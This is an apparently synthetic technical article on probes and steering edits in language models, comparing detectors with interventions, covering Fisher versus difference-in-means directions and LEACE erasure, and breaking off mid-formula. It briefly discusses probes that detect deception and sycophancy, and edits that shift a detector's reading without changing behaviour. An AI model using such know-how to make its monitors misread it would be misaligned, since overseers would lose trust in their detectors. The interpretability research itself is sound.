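# Detecting a concept with one function class and editing it with another

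## What are the detector and the edit, and how can they mismatch?

A language model computes vectors, which are lists of numbers, from the text and passes them from layer to layer. To study what a model represents, researchers fit a detector, a function that takes a vector from the middle of the network and predicts whether a concept is present, for instance whether the text is French or whether a statement is true. They also make edits, changing the vector or the weights that produce it to change the concept or the model's behaviour. Researchers usually do both, because a detector that finds a concept seems like a good guide to where and how to change it.

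The detector and the edit are both functions, but often of different kinds. A researcher may find a concept with a small neural network and then steer it with one fixed vector. A theorem may rule out every linear detector even though the layers that follow are nonlinear. A result that holds for one may then fail for the other. This has some practical importance. *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper about running detectors inside live systems, lists truthfulness and deceptive behaviour among the things they now detect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, test the same directions as detectors of deception and sycophancy and as a way to steer a model towards or away from them. A developer who subtracts a "deception direction" wants less deception, which may or may not accompany a lower detector reading.

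### Activations and the residual stream

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Both add to it, as the update rule in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) shows:

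new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each part of a layer takes its input from the stream through one linear projection and adds its output through another, so whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while an attention head often works in only 64 or 128. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

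An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Most detectors take it from the residual stream, but some take it from the output of a single head. Localization means picking the layer, head or weight that supposedly holds a concept or fact.

### Probes

A probe is a detector with parameters that a researcher fits to examples. The procedure is nearly always the same. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on them, saves the activations, fits a function to some and tests it on the rest. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and of positive and negative Yelp reviews. If the concept could appear anywhere in a passage, the researcher also has to choose how to combine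 tokens. Bajwa and Poesio compare the last token, the average over tokens and a learned weighting. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering, uses the highest-scoring token.

A linear probe computes the score w·h + b, where h is the activation, w a vector of the same length and b a number. There are several ways to get w:

- The difference in means is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. It needs no training and ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages.
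- The Fisher discriminant multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which gives less weight to directions where examples of the same class already vary a lot. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no detector of any kind ranks examples better.
- Logistic regression adjusts w and b step by step until the scores predict the labels.

Nonlinear probes can compute more than weighted sums. A quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of coordinates, and an MLP probe is a small neural network.

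The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change it.

A high AUROC shows that the probe can extract information about the concept from the activation. But the model may not use that information, as Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) stress in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* The usual way to find out whether it does is to edit the activation.

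### Edits

With h again for the activation, the common edits are these.

- An additive edit, or steering vector, replaces h with h + αv. The vector v is the same for every activation, and α sets the strength.
- A projection deletes one direction. For a vector u of length 1 it replaces h with h − (u·h)u, and afterwards all activations have the coordinate zero along u.
- An affine edit replaces h with Ph + c, for a fixed matrix P and a fixed vector c. Additive edits and projections are both special cases.
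- A general input-dependent edit computes a fresh displacement from each activation, with a formula that can be as complicated as one likes.
- A weight update changes the network's parameters, and the activations change as a result. Rank-one updates to a single weight matrix, a standard tool for rewriting stored facts, belong here.

Affine edits have a practical advantage over non-affine ones because they can be built into a model's weights. Suppose a layer computes h = Wz + d from some earlier vector z. Then Ph + c equals (PW)z + (Pd + c), so an engineer can replace W with PW and d with Pd + c once, and the edit will apply to every token without extra computation. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) builds its method on this identity. An affine edit still adapts to its input, since the displacement (P − I)h + c varies with h, but the displacement can only be an affine function of h.

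Researchers also sort edits by purpose. Concept erasure aims to make the concept unpredictable from the activations, while steering aims to change the output. Either can harm unrelated behavior, and a strong enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure an edit's side effect as the average divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit on unrelated sentences, and they compare directions only when their side effects are equal.

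### Function classes and the four clusters

A function class is the set of functions from which a researcher picks a detector or an edit, such as all linear functions or all quadratic functions. Training can find a good detector or edit only if the class contains one.

In the standard illustration, activations form four equally common clusters at (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1), and the concept is present when the two coordinates have the same sign. This is the XOR problem, and *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits Minsky and Papert with observing that no straight line separates the two classes. For any linear score w·x + b, the scores at (1,1) and (−1,−1) add up to 2b because the w terms cancel, and so do the scores at (1,−1) and (−1,1). A correct linear detector would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative,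 which is impossible because they are equal.

The quadratic score x₁·x₂, on the other hand, is +1 on both clusters with the concept and −1 on both without it.

How badly linear detectors fail here depends on the metric. The rule "present if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" gets three of the four clusters right, which is 75% accuracy. But every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because each cluster has a mirror image in its own class, and whatever a score gains at one it loses at the other. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure, says that a representation guards a concept against a class of detectors if no detector in the class achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. For linear detectors and convex losses (such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises), this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean. Both class means here are (0,0), so the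 concept is guarded against linear detectors even before any edit. A linear detector can still reach 75% accuracy because accuracy is not a convex loss. Anyone who reports that a concept is "gone" therefore has to name the class of detectors and the metric.

### What an edit can achieve

Papers on editing make three kinds of claim, which are easy to confuse because each can sound like "the edit changed the concept".

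A score claim is that a detector trained before the edit and kept fixed gives a different score after the edit. An erasure claim is that no detector in a stated class does better than a constant guess on the edited activations, even when retrained on them. A behaviour claim is about the model's output.

An edit can easily change a detector's score without erasing the concept. If the detector is linear with weights w, and the edit adds αv to every activation, the new score is the old one plus α(w·v), and a large enough α will carry every example over the threshold. But the edit moves all activations by the same amount, so the gap between the classes is as wide as before. A refitted probe works as well as it did before the edit, with the same w and a new bias b, and even the old probe has the same AUROC.

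More flexible edits can also produce a perfect score while missing part of their aim. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an experiment with a learned nonlinear edit in which a classifier trained on unedited activations assigned the converted samples to the target concept in every condition. But the error against the known correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206 as the concept became more entangled with the rest of the content. Canby and colleagues catch edits that merely exploit the quirks of one detector by training separate "validation probes" on data not used to train the probes behind the edit. But these validation probes were also trained before the edit, so a good result with them is still a score claim.

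Erasing a concept does not show whether the model's behaviour will change either. Suppose the four clusters have a third coordinate that stores the answer, x₃ = x₁·x₂. A linear detector on x₃ is then perfect, and a projection that sets x₃ to zero makes the class means equal again and leaves every refitted linear detector at chance. But if the next feed-forward block computes the answer from x₁ and x₂, which a small nonlinear network can easily do, the output will not change. *LEACE* states that guardedness limits what a model can do with a concept only if the class of detectors is expressive enough relative to the model. The model may also never have used the concept, in which case even complete erasure has no effect on its output, whatever class of detectors is chosen.

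An edit can also change a probe's score without changing the model's behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes adding a linear probe's weights to the activations at a single layer. The probe's reading at that layer moved as intended, but the shift disappeared a few layers later and the model behaved as before. The proposed explanation is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the disturbance. Steering across a range of layers made the shift last to the output.

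An edit can also change behaviour while barely moving the detector's score. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know", and compared the concept's difference in means with a random direction at equal side effect. On questions where the models gave wrong and unstable answers, the difference in means raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, and the random direction raised them by 7, 9 and 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given probe, so the random edit would barely have moved that probe's score at the edited layer. Without a control of this kind, a change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an edit worked through the detected concept.

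### Four pairings

Wu and colleagues define the detector and the edit as two separate functions, but most of the methods they test use a single vector for both. Other methods handle detection and editing separately, and it helps to have a real example of each combination.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), or ITI, fits a logistic-regression probe to every attention head, keeps the heads where the probes are most accurate, and adds a fixed shift to each. In its best-known form, the shift follows the difference in means rather than the probe's weight vector. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) uses MLP probes to choose the heads but still adds a fixed averaged vector, so the probes' curved boundaries affect where the edit happens but not its direction. *LEACE* pairs linear detectors with an affine edit, and WAQS derives an affine edit from the gradient of a quadratic probe.

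| | Additive edit | More flexible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear detector | *Inference-Time Intervention*: logistic probes choose heads, a fixed vector shifts them | *LEACE*: an affine map leaves every linear detector guessing |
| Nonlinear detector | *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*: MLP probes choose heads, a fixed vector shifts them | Zhu and Khalili: a quadratic probe supplies an affine edit |

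Methods in the top-left cell can also fail. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark of fine-grained control, applied ITI to instruction-following. On a task that asked for a fixed ending, 650 heads classified the validation examples perfectly, but the edited model scored 0.0%.

### Why linear tools are the default

Most probes and edits are linear, and the usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people mean at least three things by it. It can mean that pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ along a common direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. If all three were true together,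 the choice of probe and edit would matter much less.

Park and colleagues prove that the three notions are connected under certain conditions. If a measuring direction in their sense exists, the log-odds between "king" and "queen" as the next word are linear in the activation. If an intervening direction exists, adding it raises the probability of the target concept and does not disturb concepts that can vary independently of it. With the inner product that the paper adopts, the intervening vector is the measuring vector multiplied by the inverse covariance of the model's output word vectors. So even where the hypothesis holds exactly, measuring and intervening generally require different vectors in ordinary coordinates. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theorems apply only to the last layer, just before the model converts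 its vector into word probabilities, whereas much probing and steering is done in middle layers.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, looks false. The survey collects counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which transformers arrange in circles. The weak form, that some features are linear, has plenty of support and is hard to refute.

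The survey includes a case where the accuracy of linear probes depended on the choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues trained the probes on a small model of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. This difference can arise because color follows the same-sign rule from the four clusters, with ownership as one coordinate and the turn as the other. A stone is black if it is the current player's and Black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and White is to move.

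Real activations have more than two dimensions, and a model may store a combination such as the XOR of two features along a separate direction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that XORs of features are often linearly readable in language models, and finds in a toy model that reading them takes larger weights than reading the features themselves. It is unclear how common this is. In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter's preliminary replication got above 90% accuracy on each of two features but at most 75% on their XOR. A straight line can also reach 75% on the XOR of four equal clusters in two dimensions.

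Convenience is another reason to use linear probes. *RAPTOR* (2026), which tunes logistic probes for steering, grants that nonlinear probes can predict better, but they do not naturally yield one reusable concept vector. In the pipelines it considers, the decision to edit by adding a vector comes before anyone fits a probe, and the probe is fitted to supply that vector.

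## If both are linear, is the best probe also the best steering vector?

The best linear probe is usually not the best steering vector. The probe's weights w and a steering vector v are lists of numbers of the same length, so either can always serve as the other. But the probe turns an activation h into a score, w·h, while the steering vector changes the activation to h + αv, which the later layers then process. The probe is fitted only to activations and labels, so the fit doesn't take into account how the later layers respond to that change.

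Rescaling a network's activations changes the probe and the steering vector in opposite ways. Suppose we make the first coordinate of an activation ten times as large and divide the next layer's weights on that coordinate by ten, so the network's output stays the same. To give the same scores as before, a probe now needs a tenth of its old weight on the first coordinate, while a steering vector needs ten times its old entry there to have the same effect. Even if the two vectors were identical before the change, they now point in different directions.

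*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls the mismatch a "predict/control discrepancy" and suggests two causes. A probe can pick up correlations that the network doesn't use. The network may also have several vectors for related features, such as several related to toxicity, in which case steering needs a combination of them that can only be found by experiment. But even with a single feature and unlimited data, the best probe and the usual steering vector tend to differ, and a little algebra shows why in the two-class case.

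### Two directions from the same data

Write δ for the difference in means. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, derive it as the answer to a least-squares problem. They start from pairs of activations, h₊ from a response that shows some behaviour and h₋ from a matching response that doesn't, and look for the one vector v that brings h₋ + v as close as possible to h₊, in average squared distance. Let D = h₊ − h₋. The average squared distance between D and v splits into two parts:

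average of |D − v|² = average of |D − mean of D|² + |mean of D − v|²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v equals δ, the mean of D. This holds for classes of any shape, but it depends on the assumption that a good steering vector is one that turns negative activations into positive ones. The objective does not include the model's output.

A probe has a different aim. It should give the two classes scores that overlap as little as possible. The average scores of the classes differ by w·δ. Within a class, the scores have variance w·Σw, where Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The Fisher discriminant is the w that maximises

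(w·δ)² / (w·Σw)

Substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the ratio into (u·Σ^(−1/2)δ)² / (u·u). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when u is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)δ, so the maximizing w is Σ⁻¹δ, up to scale.

When both classes are Gaussian with covariance Σ, any linear score with weights w has an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the gap w·δ divided by the within-class standard deviation of the score, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is because the AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, and the difference between their scores is Gaussian with mean w·δ and variance 2(w·Σw).

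The two directions coincide when Σδ is a multiple of δ, for example when all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Otherwise the inverse covariance tilts the probe away from δ.

### An example with correlated noise

Let δ = (1, 0), so the classes differ on average only in the first coordinate. Both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and their covariance is 0.9.

Used as a probe, the difference in means uses only the first coordinate. The class means differ by 1 along it and the standard deviation is 1, so the AUROC is Φ(0.71), about 0.76. The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). The second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, but it shares most of the first coordinate's noise, and subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes that shared noise. The class means still differ by 1, but the variance drops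 from 1 to 0.19 and the AUROC rises to about 0.95.

Suppose we use both directions as steering vectors, and a later layer estimates the concept as 0.1h₁ + h₂. A push of length 1 along the difference in means raises this estimate by 0.1. A push of length 1 along the Fisher direction, (0.74, −0.67), changes it by 0.07 − 0.67, or about −0.60. The better probe therefore moves the estimate in the wrong direction, and by about six times as much.

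The example is extreme, because 0.1h₁ + h₂ is a terrible detector, with an AUROC of about 0.53. A push along the Fisher direction lowers the later layer's estimate only when that layer puts at least 1.11 times as much weight on h₂ as on h₁, and with this covariance no such readout has an AUROC above 0.64. If the later layer instead used the Fisher direction (1, −0.9) as its readout, a unit push along the probe would raise the estimate by 1.35, compared with 1 for a unit push along the difference in means. Which vector steers better depends on what the later layers compute, which can't be determined from the probe's accuracy.

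### The covariance turns the probe back into the difference in means

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they fitted linear classifiers to brain recordings and treated large weights as evidence that a brain region was involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one sensor records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so both get weights of the same size, although the second has nothing to do with the signal. A surgeon who used the weights to choose where to cut could cut in the wrong place.

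Their paper separates the filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal, from the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each sensor. To get the pattern from a filter w, let s = w·h be the extracted score, with all averages set to zero, and write each activation as

h = a·s + noise, with the noise uncorrelated with s

Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(h, s) = a·Var(s). Since s = w·h, the left side is Σ_h·w, where Σ_h is the covariance of the activations from both classes pooled together. So the pattern a is proportional to Σ_h·w.

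Apply this to the Fisher discriminant. If a share π of the examples has the concept, the overall covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the classes, Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ. Multiplying by w = Σ⁻¹δ gives

Σ_h·w = δ + π(1 − π)(δ·Σ⁻¹δ)δ

Both terms are multiples of δ, so the activation pattern of the best linear probe is the difference in means, up to scale. In the example above, multiplying (1, −0.9) by the within-class covariance gives (0.19, 0), which removes the misleading weight on the second coordinate.

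*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applied this idea to concept vectors in neural networks. Its method predicts activations from labels, the reverse of a probe. With binary labels, the resulting vector is again the difference between the class means. Unlike a probe's weights, this vector doesn't change when the features are rescaled.

This gives some reason to expect the difference in means to steer better. Pushing along it imitates the change in activations that normally comes with the concept, while pushing along the Fisher direction lowers h₂, which the concept never does. But the pattern only describes the activations, so the assumption that later layers respond to that change needs support from a further argument or an experiment.

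### A worst-case guarantee for the difference in means

Belrose's maximin theorem, which the research group EleutherAI published as a blog post, is such an argument for the case where nobody knows what the later layers compute. It assumes that the model has a linear readout of the concept, β·h + b, with unknown β, and that this readout predicts the researcher's labels with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The labels may be noisy, and the model's concept may differ somewhat from the researcher's, as long as this condition still holds. The loss must be convex, and it must fall as the readout's score rises on examples with the concept and rise with the score on examples without it, as cross-entropy does.

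We first show that β·δ is positive. Suppose it isn't. Then the average score of examples with the concept is no higher than the overall average, which is no higher than the average of examples without it. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss, by Jensen's inequality. Replacing both class averages with the overall average never lowers a score where the concept is present or raises one where it is absent, so the loss again cannot increase. Every example now has the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the readout. This contradicts the assumption that the readout does better than any constant guess.

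Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 gives a readout that beats a constant, after suitable scaling and shifting. For cross-entropy, suppose we take the best constant guess and add cβ·h to its logit. At c = 0, the loss changes with c at the rate −π(1 − π)(β·δ), which is negative, so a small enough positive c improves on the constant. The admissible readouts are therefore all the β in the half-space β·δ > 0.

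Adding a vector u of length 1 to the activation changes the readout by u·β. We can write β as a positive multiple of δ plus a remainder r perpendicular to δ. If u points along δ, the change is positive whatever r is, because u is perpendicular to r. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some admissible readouts have an r that points against that component and is large enough to make the total change negative. If u points opposite to δ, the change is negative for every admissible readout. The difference in means, δ, is therefore the only direction that never decreases an admissible readout, and it maximises the worst-case change.

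The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its size. In the example, readouts proportional to (0.1, 1), (0.001, 1) and (0.00001, 1) are all admissible after scaling, and a push along δ moves each one less than the one before, so the lower bound on the effect is zero. The theorem also doesn't limit what else the push changes. If β were known, the best push would be along β itself, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a quadratic readout would have a different best push at each activation). The theorem requires a linear readout. When the class means are equal, as in the four clusters of the XOR problem, no linear readout beats a constant guess, so no readout satisfies the theorem's conditions.

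### Measuring along the whole path

The theory gives two endpoints and no way of telling which one a real language model favours. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole path between them. Their directions are

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, scaled to length 1

where I is the identity matrix. A large λ swamps the covariance and leaves δ. A small λ gives the covariance more influence. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (2, −0.9), with an AUROC of about 0.87, between the two endpoints.

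An activation has thousands of coordinates, and the experiments estimate Σ from fewer examples than that, so the estimate has no inverse and the small-λ end isn't quite the Fisher discriminant. As λ goes to zero, the direction approaches the part of δ orthogonal to all the within-class variation in those examples. To make models comparable, the paper expresses λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance gets the same weight as τI, which has the same total variance but spreads it equally in every direction.

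The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer slightly before the middle. Probing was measured by AUROC on examples not used to compute the directions. Steering added a vector whose length was a times the activation's length. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the likelihood of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the best false answer. For sentiment, the prompt was the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

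All directions are compared at the same side effect, measured as the change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, the side effect is set to the level that the difference in means causes at a standard strength (a = 0.1, or 0.01 for Gemma). Every direction was run at six strengths, and its steering effect was read off where its side effect equalled that level.

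In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.98. At the difference in means, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. Under a rule set in advance, all points within one standard error of the best were treated as tied, but the best regions for probing and steering still did not overlap in any of the six combinations.

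In Gemma, the difference in means δ is a weak probe, with an AUROC of only 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, yet steering along it changes the model's behaviour. This can happen when activations vary widely along δ. The variance makes the two classes overlap, so the probe separates them poorly, but adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount regardless of the variance.

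For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21% as strongly as the difference in means in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. No direction along the path clearly beat the difference in means. The gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best probes, at λ = τ or 3τ, steered about as well as the difference in means (99–111% of its effect). An intermediate direction, chosen on one set of reviews and tested on another, did 27–56% better.

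Much of the sentiment result came from using different texts for the probe and for steering. Sadeghi and Becker first fitted and tested the probe on up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When they fitted and tested the probe on the steering prompt itself, the direction at τ steered much worse, and the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma. In the table below, 1.00 is the effect of steering with the difference in means at the same level of side effect.

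| Concept and model | Highest AUROC, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction on new data, original texts | Best direction on new data, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
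| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The one surprise with the matched texts was that, for truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at τ steered better than the difference in means. This was mainly because the effect of the difference in means fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction that came before the question in the original prompts. The best steering region still lay further towards the difference in means than the best probing region, as it did in every matched run, so this ordering is the robust finding. The difference in means is a good default for steering, but it isn't reliably the best vector.

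The order also held across depths. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference in means didn't steer at all. The best regions overlapped in four of the 59, leaving 55 with a clean separation. Rotating activations towards the direction, instead of adding a vector as in the main experiments, gave the same order in the four cases where it could reach the side-effect budget.

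Much of this follows from assuming that only the part of a push that lies along δ changes the behaviour. The effect of any other direction, relative to that of δ, is then its cosine with δ multiplied by how much harder the budget allows it to push. At λ = τ the cosines were 0.25–0.46, and the budget allowed pushes only 1.3–1.5 times as strong, too little to compensate. Over the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had correlations between 0.91 and 1.00. The prediction was too low throughout for Gemma. It was also too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so there the part of the push perpendicular to δ must have helped as well.

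The steering scores measure likelihoods, and a better margin doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. The results also cover only three models, and the truthfulness directions come from the same dataset used to test them. Detection and steering separated less clearly for "I don't know" than for truthfulness. On uncertain errors, the probe direction raised abstentions by 12 percentage points less than the difference-in-means direction did in Llama, but by only 2 points less in Qwen and by about as much in Gemma.

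### Carrying a direction to another model

If probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, they should need different treatment to move between models. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, fitted on neutral text without concept labels.

Suppose the map from model A's activations to model B's is h_B ≈ M·h_A + m. Adding a steering vector v to A's activation shifts the mapped activation by M·v, since the constant m cancels, so the steering vector to use in B is M·v. Transferring a probe with weights w from A to B requires the map in the other direction, h_A ≈ N·h_B + n. Substituting this into the probe's score w·h_A gives (Nᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the probe weights to use in B are Nᵀw.

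Using the wrong rule worked badly for some pairs of models. Probes transferred to Gemma with the steering rule reached at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe. Gemma's difference in means, transferred with the steering rule, steered the other two models 62–81% as strongly as their own did. With the probe rule, it barely steered them or steered them slightly in the opposite direction.

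With the right rules, a transferred probe kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred difference in means kept 44–93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of the 12 pairings of models and concepts. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. AUROC has a ceiling, and a probe with an AUROC near 0.97 can lose a third of its separation d′ while keeping about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by d′, the probes kept 65–79% of their separation, and their share was larger than the steering vectors' in only 9 of the 12 pairings. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 pairings were inconclusive by the preset thresholds.

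### Trained probes

The closed-form path doesn't cover logistic regression, which is what most people train. Logistic weights sometimes point in nearly the same direction as the difference in means. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two layer by layer. For compassion, the average cosine between them was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

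Training time and regularisation probably also affect how well a probe steers. Im and Li show that when logistic regression starts from weights near zero, its first gradient step points close to the difference in means, δ, and later steps can move away from it. A probe with strong regularisation or little training should therefore stay near δ, while a less constrained one should adapt more to the covariance. A logistic probe can be a decent steering vector or a poor one depending on settings that barely affect its accuracy.

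Im and Li also compared the vectors on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Adding the difference in means gave 62–90% accuracy, adding logistic weights gave 36–82%, and the difference in means did better on every behaviour. This agrees with the earlier choice in *Inference-Time Intervention* to shift heads along the difference in means. But part of the gap may exist because the logistic vector was too short. Im and Li scaled it to one standard deviation of the activations and tried multipliers only up to 3, and in the paper's own illustration a vector of this kind points roughly the right way but is much too short. They also didn't hold the two methods to the same limit on side effects.

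Bajwa and Poesio calibrated the lengths of their steering vectors so that one unit of any vector moved the average activation without the behaviour onto the average with it. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a steered transcript showed the behaviour, and measured how far its yes-or-no answer moved, where 1 is the full gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. On unfamiliar conversations about high-stakes situations, a logistic probe detected best (AUROC 0.774, against 0.737 for the difference in means), but two units of its vector moved the answer by only 0.32, against 1.34 for the difference in means. On a small deception set, the logistic vector moved the answer slightly in the wrong direction (−0.087), while the difference in means moved it by +0.046. This is the sign error from the two-dimensional example, though with 54 examples and effects this small it could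 be noise. The model's judgement of a transcript also differs from its own behaviour, and an LLM judge found little change in the text the model generated on either set.

For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. The difference in means at the last token was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 on new data, while a logistic probe that learned which tokens to weight gave the best steering vector. But the replies in this dataset differ mainly in their final word. The steering experiments used a difference in means averaged over the whole reply, which dilutes that word, and never tested the last-token version. The reversal may therefore come from the choice of tokens.

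The largest gap between detection and steering comes from a study of conflicts between system and user instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contradictory formatting and style instructions and trained probes to predict which side it would follow. With each method at its best layer, the Fisher direction reached 97% balanced accuracy, logistic regression 92% and the difference in means 81%. Predicting from only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the prompts gave 80%. The Fisher direction and the difference in means were almost perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.022.

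The Fisher direction was nearly useless as a steering vector. On four of the conflicts, the model followed the system instruction in 13.2% of its coherent responses without steering and 15.6% with it, and steering also caused refusals and repetition. This fits the path experiment, where steering for truthfulness had almost no effect when the covariance was lightly regularised, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues also regularised it very lightly.

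But the vector that did work also came from probes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe for each of the four conflicts and averaged their directions. Adding the average raised compliance to 53.0%, which none of the four directions could do alone. At a somewhat lower strength, compliance was between 11% and 26% with the individual directions and 39.5% with the averaged one. Each probe may correct for noise specific to its own conflict, and averaging may cancel these corrections while keeping the part the directions share. The experiment didn't include steering with the difference in means, so it is unclear whether that simpler vector would have done as well.

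## What does linear erasure guarantee?

Linear erasure guarantees that no linear detector can predict the concept from the edited activations with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. This holds even for detectors trained after the edit. But the rest of the network isn't linear, so the next layer can make the concept linearly detectable again. Even a linear classifier can reveal some information about the concept when it turns its scores into a decision.

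The standard method for linear erasure, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), is an affine edit. For a concept with two classes, it uses both the Fisher discriminant and the difference in means.

### Equal means

*LEACE* proves that these conditions are equivalent:

- Both classes have the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.
- For every convex loss, no linear detector has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

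Let the label be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let π be the share of examples with the concept. The covariance between activation and label is π times the gap between the mean activation with the concept and the overall mean. This equals π(1 − π)δ, where δ is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it, so the covariance is zero exactly when these two means are equal.

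Two steps from the proof of the maximin theorem establish the link to the third condition. If the class means are equal, every linear score has the same average in both classes, so by Jensen's inequality a constant does at least as well as any linear score. If the means differ, δ isn't zero, and adding a small multiple of δ·h to the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a convex loss, so the third condition fails.

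With more than two classes, every class mean has to equal the overall mean. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the means. On new text, sampling error will leave the class means slightly different after the edit, and a detector may pick up the difference.

### The smallest edit that equalises the means

An affine edit Ph + c turns the difference in means into Pδ. The edit therefore erases the concept linearly exactly when Pδ = 0, and c makes no difference. Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything else too. LEACE is the affine edit that meets it while moving the activations as little as possible, in average squared distance. Its general formula is

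h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

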